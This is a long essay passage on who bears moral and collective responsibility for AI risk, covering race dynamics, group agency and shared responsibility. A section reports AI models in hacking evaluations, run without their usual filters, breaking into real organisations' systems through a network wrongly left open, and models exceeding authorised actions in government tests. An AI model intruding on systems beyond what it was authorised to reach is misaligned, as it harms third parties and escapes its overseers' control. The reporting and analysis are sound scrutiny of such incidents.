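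On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of Anthropic's internal data. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied the same day that the speed of progress determines how quickly the risks increase. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also said that Anthropic had withheld details of what was driving the speedup, partly to avoid giving others a roadmap for going faster.

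After all this, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI can't plausibly say that nobody told them AI might be catastrophic. They can say that they don't know how a catastrophe would happen, but that is a much weaker excuse. Someone who stores fireworks in the basement of a block of flats is responsible for the danger even if they don't know what might set the fireworks off.

The excuse of ignorance fails even if the warnings are insincere, because a person who writes an insincere warning still knows what it says. A cynic might think the warnings are advertising, since a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one, and Quartz thought that Amodei's January essay read partly as a positioning statement. This may be a reason to doubt that he means every word, but it doesn't make him ignorant. The excuse isn't much better for a lab whose head has said less. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs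 Meta, could read the 2023 statement even though he didn't sign it.

The statements are also fairly general. A lab can accept that AI as a whole is dangerous and honestly believe that its next model is not. Whether that belief excuses the lab depends on how hard it looked for risks. Anthropic, for example, wrote an internal report on its risks in August 2026 and asked METR to review the part about misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. A lab that asks outsiders to look for risks has a better claim to have looked than one that doesn't, but it can't use a clean review as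 an excuse if it kept worrying evidence from the reviewers.

A lab also cannot assume that the government will catch what it misses. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared AI to two hobbits trying to rouse a tree, and political institutions to the tree, which needs a whole day to say hello. Someone who believes this knows that regulators are unlikely to step in quickly.

### Convenient optimism

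If a moral rule against helping a dangerous company binds only people who believe in the danger, the easiest way for a lab to avoid blame is to hire people who don't read about it. Suppose two executives release equally dangerous models. One has studied the evidence for a year and puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%. The other puts it at 0.01%, mainly because he stops reading whenever an article mentions extinction.

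One can still blame him for his earlier decision to stop reading, because he knew then that his company was building something that many informed people feared. He didn't need to agree with them to see that he ought to find out why, so he is to blame for his optimism and for at least some of what he does because of it. A new engineer who has only ever heard colleagues laugh at the subject has a better excuse, since she may never have decided to ignore it.

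An executive who reads everything and still reaches the answer that suits him is a harder case. If a risk estimate of 5% would wipe out most of the value of his shares, he should be suspicious of how easily he arrived at 0.01%. He can ask himself whether he would have accepted equally weak evidence for a conclusion that cost him money. Outsiders can rarely apply this test to him, so it seems better to judge labs by what a careful lab in the same position would believe.

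This standard also reduces the penalty for honesty. If people treated each public warning as a confession, labs would stop issuing them. But the standard doesn't excuse the executive who puts the risk at 5% either, because going ahead with a danger one has recognised is usually worse than carelessly failing to recognise it. She needs a justification for the release that her colleague never thought to look for.

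### Who thought the network was closed

People in a company or an industry often know different parts of what matters. AI labs hire the security firm Irregular to test how well their models can hack. The models attack made-up companies in a simulated network. In 2026, some of these networks were connected to the internet when they were not supposed to be, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered the systems of real organisations.

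Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open internet connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. Anthropic believed that its models had no internet access, and had told them so. It had also left off the monitoring and filters that it puts on its public products, to measure what the models could do without them. It acknowledges that leaving these off is safe only if the test environment is properly sealed, which it thought Irregular had ensured.

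Irregular made a false assumption too. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers invented a name for a target and believed it belonged to nobody, but the name matched a real web address that their background check had missed. Irregular says the internet access was unintentional and promises to agree on each test's setup and assumptions more clearly with its customers. Its account doesn't say which safeguards it had expected the labs to supply.

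The companies described the fault in noticeably different ways:

- Anthropic said that both companies could have checked the connections beforehand and read the logs more thoroughly, and that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".
- OpenAI (2026) blamed a misconfigured test environment, but said it would review how it agrees on isolation and monitoring with outside testers.
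- Meta spoke of a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed.
- Google said that its model had stopped by itself in all three of its cases. As ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports, it concluded that its safety checks had worked and that it had no need to announce the incidents.

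Google's answer is the least convincing. Google says that the intrusions did no harm, which matters for how serious they were, but the safeguard it praises began to work only after the model was inside somebody else's system.

Meta may well be right about who misconfigured the network, but that doesn't settle who was at fault. A climber who steps off a cliff without looking at the rope is partly to blame, even if a partner tied it badly. Relying on someone else's safeguard is reasonable if you have checked that it exists, or if checking would be very difficult. Here, checking seems to have been fairly easy. Anthropic's earliest incident was in April. It began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a separate break-in by its own models, and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

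Anthropic and Irregular were both probably culpably ignorant, because somebody could have tested whether the network was connected before running a hacking program on it. In their defence, the incidents were rare, and nobody could be expected to come across them by chance. Anthropic found six runs out of 141,006, and Irregular points out that the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity even when nothing has gone wrong. The harm also seems to have been limited.

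Better communication about the internet connection would not have prevented every such incident. The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in its own tests, so nobody was mistaken about whether they had it. According to OpenAI, the institute identified 19 events in which models from OpenAI and another lab went beyond what it had authorised. The institute had not explicitly told the models how they could use the internet, which it considers a possible cause.

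Any lab that runs such tests now knows that a contractor's network may be open, so it will have a much weaker excuse next time. Labs could learn from these incidents more easily if companies disclosed them sooner. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined to go into details when asked on 7 August whether other clients had been affected. Google's incidents became public in September, though Irregular says it told all the affected labs in late July. Irregular may have owed its clients confidentiality, but a firm that keeps quiet about a dangerous mistake gives other firms a better excuse for repeating it.

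### What developers say and whom the public blames

Colleagues inside a lab rely on one another in much the same way. An engineer may assume that the safety team has checked a model, while the safety team assumes that she would have mentioned anything odd. *Excuses, excuses* (2025), an article in *AI & Society*, examines how AI developers talk about their responsibility. It compares developers' answers to researchers in earlier studies with the excuses that Dennis Thompson and Helen Nissenbaum associated with many hands. It also draws on the philosopher Arthur Applbaum's work on adversary roles, such as a defence lawyer's, in which people claim that their job permits what would otherwise be wrong.

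The article concludes that the industry puts developers at the centre of its business but hardly treats them as moral agents, and that this is unjustifiable. It also finds evidence that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their job description. But they lack a professional community that could scrutinise their choices, and often a workplace that lets them act on their judgement. If this is right, an engineer who says "it wasn't my job to ask" may be accurately describing how the lab works. That would partly excuse the engineer, and it would count against the managers who arranged the work that way.

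The public doesn't seem very willing to excuse developers. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants in total. In one, 209 Americans read about an AI system that rejected a job applicant. The system either gave no reason, said she lacked experience, or said it had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants then rated from 0 to 6 how much the system, its developer and the employer were to blame.

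An explanation did not by itself change how much people blamed anyone. But the sexist explanation increased blame for the developer and the employer, though not for the system. The version people read accounted for about 17% of the variation in blame for the developer and 8% for the employer.

In another study, 406 people read about a hospital whose AI system classified a woman with symptoms of a heart attack as non-critical. In some versions she waited eight hours and received medication, and in others she died. Her death increased blame for every party, especially the hospital. Leaving aside the effect of the system's explanation, the outcome accounted for about 7% of the variation in blame for the hospital and 2% for the developer and the machine. On average, people rated the hospital's responsibility for ensuring a correct decision at 4.71, the developer's at 4.40 and the machine's at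 3.26.

The third study failed to change how autonomous the system seemed to participants. But their written answers suggested that people blame a machine mainly if they think it makes sense to blame machines at all.

Participants generally blamed the developer and the user together, so a lab that blames its customers shouldn't expect the public to forgive it. But the stories didn't include what the developer knew or what its competitors were doing, so the studies can't show how people would react to a plea of ignorance or competitive pressure. The participants' judgements also aren't a safe guide to what anyone deserves, because they blamed the hospital more when the patient died, even though it had used the same system in the same way. A lab that has been lucky so far may likewise get less blame than it deserves.

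### Whether competition is a kind of duress

A lorry driver who smuggles a package because a gang has threatened to kill his son acts under duress, and most people would excuse him. Legal rules vary, but they typically require a threat of death or serious injury that a person of reasonable firmness would have given in to. He must also have had no safe way out, such as going to the police. English courts don't accept duress as a defence to murder, and the American Model Penal Code denies it to anyone who recklessly put himself in a situation where such threats were probable, for example by joining the gang.

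A lab that slows down may lose customers, staff and investors, or even go bankrupt. Competitive pressure isn't duress in the legal sense, which usually requires a threat of death or serious injury, but it might still reduce blame. A shop assistant who lies to a customer to keep her job is less to blame than one who lies for fun.

However, the harm has to be proportionate to the threat. In the five-lab example, a lab that stops saves about 18,000 lives in expectation, and avoiding bankruptcy can't excuse a risk of that size. A lab also usually has options between racing and closing down, such as going a little slower or asking the government to restrain all the labs. An engineer who would lose her visa along with her job has a better excuse than her employer does.

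Amodei has been frank about the commercial pressure, and Quartz reports that his January essay called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". But a lab can choose to add to the pressure on itself. NDTV reports that in early November 2026 Anthropic was planning a public share offering that might be the largest ever. Anthropic may need the money to keep up with its rivals, but a company that takes on shareholders who expect growth can't later claim it had no part in creating that pressure.

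In the five-lab race, each lab is also under pressure from the other four and adds to the pressure on them. But a lab that reluctantly matches its rivals' pace has a better excuse than the lab that set it, especially if it has tried to get everyone to slow down. A lab that joined when the race was already under way, as Anthropic and xAI did, knew it would face this pressure. Its founders may answer that they joined to make the outcome safer, but this is the safer-hands version of the replaceability argument. It claims that they did the right thing, whereas someone who pleads duress admits having done something that would normally be wrong.

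### Whether there is a race

A lab can't claim that competition forces it to hurry unless hurrying is in its interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that people often overlook this. Competitors may try hard to win something that isn't worth winning. For example, several cities may be dragging wooden horses through their gates as fast as they can, each afraid that its enemies will get the treasure first. If the horses might be full of soldiers, the other cities' haste is a poor reason for any city to hurry.

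Grace points out that people use the AI race to justify imposing serious harm on others and giving up on coordination. Both justifications hold only if the incentives really are those of a race, and the fact that people are racing doesn't establish that.

A hypothetical example shows when competition gives labs a reason to hurry. Two labs compete for a prize worth 100 to the winner. If both go at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning, and if only one hurries, it wins. Each lab that hurries adds 10 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe, in which each lab would lose C. Whatever its rival does, a lab that hurries raises its expected winnings by 50 and its expected loss by 0.1 × C. Hurrying therefore benefits a lab if C is less than 500.

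If C is 300, each lab does better by hurrying, although both would be better off if neither did, so the competitive pressure is real. If C is 1,000, each lab does better by going slowly even if the other hurries, so a lab that races is making a mistake. If the labs race in both cases, an outside observer would see the same frantic activity.

People who think a catastrophe would kill them and their families would presumably consider it well over five times as bad as winning is good. They might still have an incentive to hurry if they thought hurrying added much less than 10 percentage points to the risk. So the more danger a lab admits to creating by hurrying, the less it can claim that self-interest forces it to hurry.

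Losing might also be much worse than missing out on a prize. If the winner could dominate the loser, leaving it another 400 worse off, a lab would gain 250 rather than 50 by hurrying. Hurrying would then be worthwhile for the lab until C reached 2,500. Appeals to China usually rely on this reasoning. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, quote the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment".

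Arbel and Tokson think that such arguments exaggerate what a country can win. They argue that AI has no finish line and that a leader's discoveries soon spread to its competitors. They too give the example of OpenAI's o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later, although OpenAI had kept quiet about its methods. If leads are this short, losing one matters less, and hurrying may mostly help rivals go faster. Arbel and Tokson add that, for labs that neglect safety, the idea of a race is either a real pressure or "a convenient alibi".

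Their case is weakest if AI can speed up its own development, because a small lead could then grow. They doubt it would grow fast enough to last. But METR believes that help from AI explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which makes a lasting lead somewhat more plausible than it looked when they made their case in May. This is far from proof, since Anthropic's rivals may be accelerating too, and McCandlish says METR also found that AI alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training models.

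Amodei takes the threat from China seriously. In January he wrote that China was several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that America shouldn't help it catch up during this critical period (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If he is right, American labs could probably slow down a little together without losing to China. Any one lab is kept from slowing down largely by pressure from the others, and relieving that pressure doesn't require a treaty with China.

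The belief in a race can also help create one. Arbel and Tokson describe how each country treats the other's investment as a threat and responds by investing more, which seems to confirm that the threat was real. A lab that tells politicians the country must win no matter what, and later says it can't slow down because the government wants speed, helped create the pressure it now cites.

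## Whether companies, an industry and states can be responsible as groups

Excusing a lab because of ignorance or pressure means assuming that it can know about a danger, ignore a warning and give in to its rivals, much as a person can. Some philosophers think this is only a manner of speaking, and that any blame belongs to the people who work there. On that view, nobody is to blame if each of those people has a good excuse. But if a lab can be responsible as a group, it may be to blame even when its staff are not, and perhaps an industry or a state could be too.

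### What a company needs to be an agent

In their book *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defended the idea of a group agent, an organisation that can form judgments and act on them through its own decision procedure. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, starts by defining an agent as something that has beliefs about how things are, has goals, and acts on its surroundings to pursue those goals in light of its beliefs. This definition covers people, animals, robots and companies, and arguably even a thermostat, which registers the temperature, has a target and turns on the heating.

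Nobody blames a thermostat for a cold house, so List adds three conditions for being fit to be held responsible:

- Moral agency. The agent can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and those judgments can guide what it does.
- Relevant information. It has what it needs to make such judgments, or could reasonably get it.
- Free choice. It has enough freedom and control over what it does.

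These conditions are close to those for blaming a person, and a typical lab seems able to meet them. Its test reports record what it believes about a model, its plans set out what it wants, and its management can cancel a release because the model is too dangerous. Competitive pressure limits its freedom but does not usually remove it.

### A board that overrules its members

One could still suspect that "the lab believes" is shorthand for "most of the people in charge believe". A puzzle called the discursive dilemma shows that it can't always be. Suppose a lab's board has three members, who all agree that the lab should release its new model if, and only if, the lab has tested it properly and its safeguards will hold. They vote as follows:

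| | Has the lab tested the model properly? | Will the safeguards hold? | Should the lab release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each member is consistent, the majority accepts both reasons for releasing the model and then refuses to release it. The board could avoid this by voting only on the release, but then it couldn't explain its decision, because most members think the lab has tested the model properly and most think the safeguards will hold. If its rules instead require it to vote on the two reasons and do whatever follows from those votes, the lab releases the model on the official view that it is ready, although two of the three members think it isn't.

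List and Pettit proved that any method of combining judgments that meets a few natural requirements, not just majority voting, will sometimes produce a contradiction. To be consistent, a group therefore has to let its view on some questions differ from its members' views.

Suppose instead that Chloe agrees with Ben that the lab has tested the model but the safeguards will fail. The members still answer yes, no and no to the question of release, but they now vote two to one that the safeguards will fail, so the lab keeps the model back. Knowing what every member thinks about releasing the model is therefore not enough to work out what the lab will decide.

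### When no member wanted the result

In the table, Ana at least agreed with the release, but adding a third condition can leave nobody in favor. Suppose the original votes stand, but the lab should also release the model only if customers would report any trouble in time. Ana thinks they wouldn't, while Ben and Chloe think they would. Each of the three conditions now passes by two votes to one, so the lab releases the model even though no board member thinks it should.

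Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees (2011) call an outcome like this a responsibility void if no member of the group can be held responsible for it. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, notes that several prominent examples come from group decision procedures, including one of Pettit's that Braham and van Hees summarise. Braham and van Hees ask whether each member contributed to the outcome and had a reasonable opportunity not to. Ana contributed by voting that the lab had tested the model properly. She could have avoided this only by voting against what she believed, and it is hard to blame her for answering honestly.

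However, board members can normally see what their votes will lead to. Once all three conditions have passed, Ana can point out that nobody in the room wants to release the model, and she can ask for another discussion. If she keeps quiet, she is letting the lab release a model she considers unsafe, and her honest vote no longer excuses her.

It is harder to hold any individual responsible if nobody sees every part of a decision. One team might decide whether the tests were good enough, another assess the safeguards, and a third study the customers, while a release manager just checks that all three teams approved. This is a plausible way to run a large company. Whoever set up the process should have asked what would happen if each team were slightly too confident, but they may have left the company years ago.

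### The individualist objection

A disaster similar to the invented case of the worn door seal happened in 1987, when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the company had terrible safety standards at every level. Yet, as List recounts, the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster, because the law required a guilty individual and did not treat the company as one.

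Individualists about responsibility hold that only human beings can be responsible, so no blame is left over once each person has received their share. The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that ascribing beliefs to a group is metaphorical. On his view, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law just means that all or most industrial workers are determined to resist it.

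List thinks Quinton may be right about the working class, which has no procedure for deciding anything. But the same translation fails for the board, because the lab treats the model as ready while most of its members do not. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) adds an argument from the social sciences. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents with goals, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. If we can't explain an organisation's behaviour any other way, we have a provisional reason to think it really is an agent, just as physicists have reason to believe in gravity.

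This argument supports the claim that companies are agents more strongly than the claim that they can be blamed. List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's model of a self-interested agent better than any human being does. But such a firm might have no conscience. Showing that a lab is fit to be blamed requires evidence that moral objections can change what it does, such as a release it cancelled for safety reasons.

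Individualists can also point out that a company does nothing unless somebody in it acts, and that person is already a responsible agent. List replies that contributing to what a company does is not the same as doing it. He thinks members are responsible for its actions only as far as they carried them out knowingly and willingly, authorised them, or designed the organisation. At a lab, these might be the manager who launches the model, the board that approves it and the founders who wrote the voting rules. Their combined responsibility may not match what we would assign to one person who had done it all.

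Greater harm does not obviously mean greater fault. Someone who drops a lit cigarette end in a warehouse is no more careless because the warehouse turned out to be full. List himself concedes that an unwelcome gap in responsibility does not prove that a group is responsible. If pedestrians in a town centre are caught in an unforeseeable stampede, nobody is to blame, and looking for a guilty collective is wishful thinking.

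The better reason to blame the ferry company is that its way of working was faulty. Its sloppiness could outlast any particular manager, and the company had the means to notice and correct it. List regards corporate responsibility as additional to that of managers, so blaming the company doesn't excuse them.

In *The future of AI in our hands?*, Persson and Hedlund (2021) doubt that companies and states can be responsible in any deep sense, since they aren't conscious. They still assign responsibilities to them, because this is practical and the law already does it. That is probably enough for deciding which organisation should prevent a harm. It is less satisfying for blame, since anger at a company makes little sense if the company isn't conscious.

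### When some of the members are machines

A company whose rules let staff raise concerns only about costs and deadlines might not be a moral agent. It would be perverse if a lab could escape blame by abolishing its safety committee, though the people who abolished it could still be to blame for what the lab did afterwards.

Companies may reach a similar position without intending to. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, imagines a future Boeing in which AI systems do many of the jobs of engineers, managers and inspectors. He thinks Boeing can understand moral matters today because its human members can. If AI systems lack that understanding, as many philosophers believe, the company keeps it only through the people who remain. It is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply that understanding to the action, which requires people in the right positions.

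On this view, a lab that let its models decide when to release their successors might not be culpable for a reckless release, even if it employed hundreds of people in other departments. It would still be culpable for handing over the decision if people had made that choice. Storrs-Fox concludes that regulators and company leaders should care about where in an organisation humans work, as well as how many there are.

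The philosopher Isaac Taylor argued in a 2024 paper that group responsibility is mostly unhelpful when an AI system causes harm that nobody could have predicted. Some models of collective responsibility do not apply to such cases. Others do, but the sort of responsibility they provide doesn't remove the problems usually associated with having nobody responsible. For example, a widow who wants someone to understand what they did to her husband may not get much from a statement that the manufacturer was collectively at fault.

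Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, answers that for military systems, a human will almost always be obviously responsible for the decision to deploy them and for what follows. Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, sees a choice between treating gaps in individual responsibility for AI as cases of the problem of many hands and accepting that collectives can be responsible.

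Wood's reply seems right about the race case too, because people decide to train and release a model even if it may behave unpredictably. However, his reply doesn't cover every case of delegation. Managers at thousands of employers may each choose to automate hiring without any of them deciding that rejected applicants should have nobody left to appeal to.

### Whether the AI industry is an agent

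The AI industry has no board, no common budget and no way of settling disagreements, so it doesn't meet List and Pettit's conditions, even though newspapers write about what it "wants". If OpenAI and Google both decide to build larger models, they make two separate decisions, and there is no body that could have considered both together and chosen differently.

The philosopher Stephanie Collins distinguishes three kinds of collective. A diffuse collective, such as everyone who uses plastic, has no common goal and no procedure for making decisions as a group. The members of a teleological collective, such as the plastics lobby, share a goal and respond to one another as they pursue it, but they also lack such a procedure. An agential collective, such as a company, has a procedure for group decisions. Rival labs are mostly a diffuse collective, though they become a teleological one if they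 all lobby against the same law.

Collins thinks that even a diffuse collective can be a cause. She borrows the example of a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson disc, the best explanation is that the disc was red, because a scarlet one would have had the same effect. Likewise, if a disaster is certain once any three labs race, it may be more accurate to say that racing labs caused it than that three particular labs did. But she denies that diffuse collectives can bear blame or duties, because they can't decide anything. She thinks much the same of lobbies, though their members can be blamed individually for joining a harmful effort.

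Knudsen, in *A Pluralist Approach to Joint Responsibility*, objects that philosophers have recognised too few kinds of responsible group, since people also direct their anger at groups that lack some of the abilities of a rational agent. People certainly feel such anger at AI companies. But the industry as a whole cannot receive an angry letter, so if a letter to "the industry" changes anything, it is because particular companies read it.

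Virginia Held had already argued in 1970 that a collection of strangers can sometimes be to blame for not becoming a group. In one example, three pedestrians who don't know each other find a man trapped in a collapsed building and bleeding to death. They can save him only by working together, but they disagree about how, and he dies. Perhaps none of them can be blamed for failing to carry out a particular plan, because they never agreed on one. Held thought they could be blamed for failing to organise themselves to choose one.

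Labs are in some ways better placed to cooperate than the pedestrians who came across the man in the rubble. They have had years rather than minutes to act, and the heads of three of them signed the same warning about extinction in 2023, so they can't claim to be unaware of the danger. But each pedestrian presumably cared more about the man's survival than about being the one to save him, and none of them had anything to lose by cooperating.

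The philosopher Stanley Bates objected that the groups in Held's examples already have at least an informal way of deciding, since three people on a street can talk to each other. Competing companies can also do this but ten million users of AI can't, so Held's argument fits the race case better than the delegation case.

It also leaves unclear who should do the organising, because a collection that can't make decisions can't decide to become a group. Collins avoids this problem by arguing that when only a group could do what morality requires and no such group exists, each member of the collection has a duty to take steps towards forming one, in response to what the others do. A pedestrian who shouts "let's lift this beam together" and gets no answer has done her part, and the blame falls on those who walked past. Similarly, a lab that seriously proposed a joint body and got no reply would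 be less to blame for the lack of one than the labs that ignored it. A hospital can't organise all the users of AI, but it can raise the matter with other hospitals.

### Responsibility without blame

Collins's duty is forward-looking, so a party can have it without having done anything wrong. The political theorist Iris Marion Young built an account of responsibility on this idea, using sweatshop clothing as her main example. Someone who buys a cheap shirt has usually not wronged the woman who sewed it, and may have no better option. But by buying it he takes part in a system that exploits her. On Young's "social connection model", everyone whose actions contribute to such a system shares a responsibility to change it, which they can fulfil only by acting with others. Young meant her model to supplement blame for identifiable wrongdoers.

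People can't work on every injustice they are connected to, so Young offered four parameters for deciding what a particular party should do. Power is its influence over the system. Privilege is what it gains from the system, which usually means it can afford to change. Interest is its stake in whether things change. Collective ability is how easily it can act with others through organisations that already exist. Here is a rough application to the AI race:

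| | Power | Privilege | Interest | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab | Sets its own pace and influences its rivals' | Large profits or investment | Would gain from a safer race but lose income by slowing | Has only a few rivals to talk to |
| Chip supplier | Can influence who gets chips and on what terms | Earns money whichever lab wins | Sells more chips if the race speeds up | Already deals with every lab |
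| Government | Can bind every lab in its territory | Tax revenue and military strength | Must protect its citizens but fears falling behind | Has ministries, courts and treaties |
| Ordinary user | Very little alone | Convenience | Could lose as much as anyone | Unions, parties and consumer groups |

A search for the guilty party might overlook the chip supplier because it runs no dangerous experiments. Under the model, the supplier still shares responsibility because it deals with every lab and could attach safety conditions to its sales. The ordinary user has plenty of reason to want change but hardly any power to bring it about, so her responsibility is mostly to put pressure on others, for instance by supporting a candidate who takes the problem seriously. Choosing a different chatbot would probably achieve less.

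In *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI*, Buddeberg draws on Young and the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel to argue that this shared responsibility also includes questioning the rules. People should ask whether AI systems are just and whether the standards they use to judge those systems are still adequate. That seems reasonable when the technology changes faster than the rules, but it is hard to say when anyone has done enough questioning.

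### Three cyclists and four boats

Luciano Floridi goes further than Young and would hold every contributor fully responsible by default. *Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) deals with harms that result from many actions that are each morally neutral, as in the delegation case. Ethics usually focuses on what people intended, and because nobody intends such a harm, nobody seems responsible for it. Floridi proposes to start from the state of whoever is affected and work backwards. He borrows this idea from the training of neural networks, where a program traces an error in the output back through the network and adjusts the connections that produced it.

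Floridi's procedure is to identify the harm and everyone whose actions helped cause it, treat each of them as equally and maximally responsible, correct the outcome, and repeat until the result is acceptable. Someone can escape responsibility by showing that she wasn't involved. Everyone must know about the arrangement in advance, and know that the others know. Floridi hopes that people will then restrain themselves and one another before the harm occurs.

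He illustrates this with two Dutch court cases. Dutch traffic rules allow two cyclists to ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the Supreme Court held that when a third joins, each of the three is entirely responsible, because any of them can easily correct the violation. On one river, three boats may moor side by side, but not four. In 1931 the same court held that only the fourth boat was responsible, because it was much harder for the other three to correct the violation.

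A lab can drop back, as a cyclist can, but if it stops, four others may keep racing, whereas the cyclists' offence ends when any one of them brakes. A hospital in the delegation case looks more like one of the first three boats, because it adopted its system when few others had, and may now be unable to manage without it. A company that enters the race late, knowing regulators are already overstretched, looks rather like the fourth boat.

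Floridi accepts that it can be unfair to hold someone responsible for a harm she couldn't have avoided. He calls some of these cases tragic and says that in the others, advance notice at least partly makes up for the unfairness. He also worries that careful people will become too careful while reckless ones rely on them. A prudent cyclist might never ride beside anyone, and a cautious hospital might reject a system that would save lives while a careless one buys it with little thought. His remedies include offering incentives to take reasonable risks and assigning responsibility in proportion to a party's ability to avoid the harm.

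This last adjustment brings Floridi close to Persson and Hedlund, who apply five principles from climate ethics to guiding AI: effectiveness, equality, desert, need and ability. They find that ability matters whichever principle one prefers, so big companies and the governments of rich countries should probably take on more than most individuals. But ability can change, so if it would be fairer for ordinary people to have a larger role, others may have a duty to give them the knowledge and power to play it.

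Persson and Hedlund also argue that responsibility requires corresponding influence. A lab that tells its customers to use its products responsibly should therefore give them a practical way to do so, such as a setting that sends doubtful cases to a human. In related work on technical experts, Persson and Hedlund argue that people who build AI should look beyond whether it works as intended. A recommendation system can do exactly what its designers wanted and still leave people seeing only opinions they already hold. Its designers are better placed than most to foresee this, though investors and users also influence what they build.

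### When everyone is responsible

Sharing responsibility this widely may weaken it. If a lab, its chip supplier, several governments and ten million users are all responsible for making AI safe, each can wait for somebody else to begin. Floridi claims that the more people are responsible for a bad outcome, the more likely it is that some of them will call for caution. This may be true of a small group whose members can easily warn one another, but in a large crowd each person has less influence and more people around them who are also doing nothing.

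The philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised a related objection to Young, who wanted people to concentrate on what they should do next instead of feeling guilty about the past. But today's duty will eventually be in the past. If someone has neglected a responsibility for ten years, Nussbaum thought, it is hard to see why they shouldn't be blamed. Otherwise they could go on neglecting it forever without ever being to blame.

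Both objections are much weaker if the duties are specific. "Society must guide AI wisely" is too vague for anyone to clearly fail at it, but if a chip supplier undertakes to report unusually large orders by a certain date, anyone can check whether it has. The duties also need to be unequal, because users would rightly find it absurd to have the same duty as a chief executive, who would find that duty undemanding.

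### States that fund, permit and compete

Many states compete in the AI race, though they are often treated as its referees. They fund research, buy AI for their armed forces, allow labs to build data centres and sell their products, and urge their own companies to beat foreign ones. List counts states among the group agents, and the *Herald of Free Enterprise* problem arises for them too, since a ministry may act badly even when each of the hundreds of officials involved did only a little.

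Storrs-Fox gives the example of Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known risk, and the state then covered it up. When the final report came out in May 2024, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, apologised on behalf of the state. Sunak had been a child when much of the harm was done, so the apology makes little sense as one for his own conduct, but it does make sense if the state is an agent that outlasts its ministers. By the same reasoning, a government that takes office after a reckless AI programme has begun still has to answer for it.

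A government can contribute to a danger by permitting it. List includes regulators among those who may share responsibility for an organisation's actions by authorising them. A government that studies a lab's plans and licenses them is in a fairly similar position to a board member who votes for them. A government that never considered the plans hasn't authorised them, though it may be to blame for failing to examine them.

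A state probably has a larger duty than any lab because it can regulate. A lab that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals, but a law can slow all the labs in a country at once, so none loses ground to the others. Only the state can do this without every lab's agreement. Persson and Hedlund suggest that governments may also have to make it possible for individuals to act responsibly, for instance by giving people a right to see a human being after an automated system turns them down.

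A lab might argue that this relieves it of its own duty, because companies should compete as hard as the law allows and leave the public interest to elected governments, which have a better claim to define it. The argument has some merit, since few people would want a handful of executives to decide how much risk a country should accept. If a government had understood the danger, held a public debate and set a limit, a lab that kept to the limit could reasonably say that much of the responsibility for the remaining risk lay with the state.

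But the argument holds only if the government knows what the lab knows and is free to act on it. A lab often understands its models better than any official does, and may have lobbied against the rules it says it is waiting for. A restaurant that serves fish it knows is bad can't excuse itself by saying that the hygiene inspector hasn't visited. The state can also take on responsibility without reducing the lab's, just as a father watching his child by a river doesn't become half as responsible when the mother arrives.

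A lab has a better excuse if the state compels it. If a government orders a lab to hand over a model for military use and threatens to jail its managers, the lab is much less free than one that is short of money. A lab that sought the military contract can't use this excuse for the work it volunteered to do.

States can also argue that other states would go ahead anyway, and their position is harder than a lab's in one respect, because no government has authority over them. An international organisation could do part of that job, but Collins points out that such bodies have only the powers their member states give them. If an AI agency can't inspect a data centre because its members refused to let it, most of the blame belongs to those members. A small country with no labs that voted for inspections and lost is much less to blame than a powerful one that blocked them. But the small country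 might still control something the labs need, such as cheap electricity, and could join with other small countries in setting conditions for its use.

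## Legal liability when many parties contribute

Courts dealt with the problem of many hands long before AI systems existed. Tort law, which compensates people for injuries, normally requires a claimant to prove that the defendant's wrongful conduct more likely than not caused the harm. That can be impossible when several parties might have caused it, so judges have sometimes relaxed the rule.

### Two hunters and two hundred drug companies

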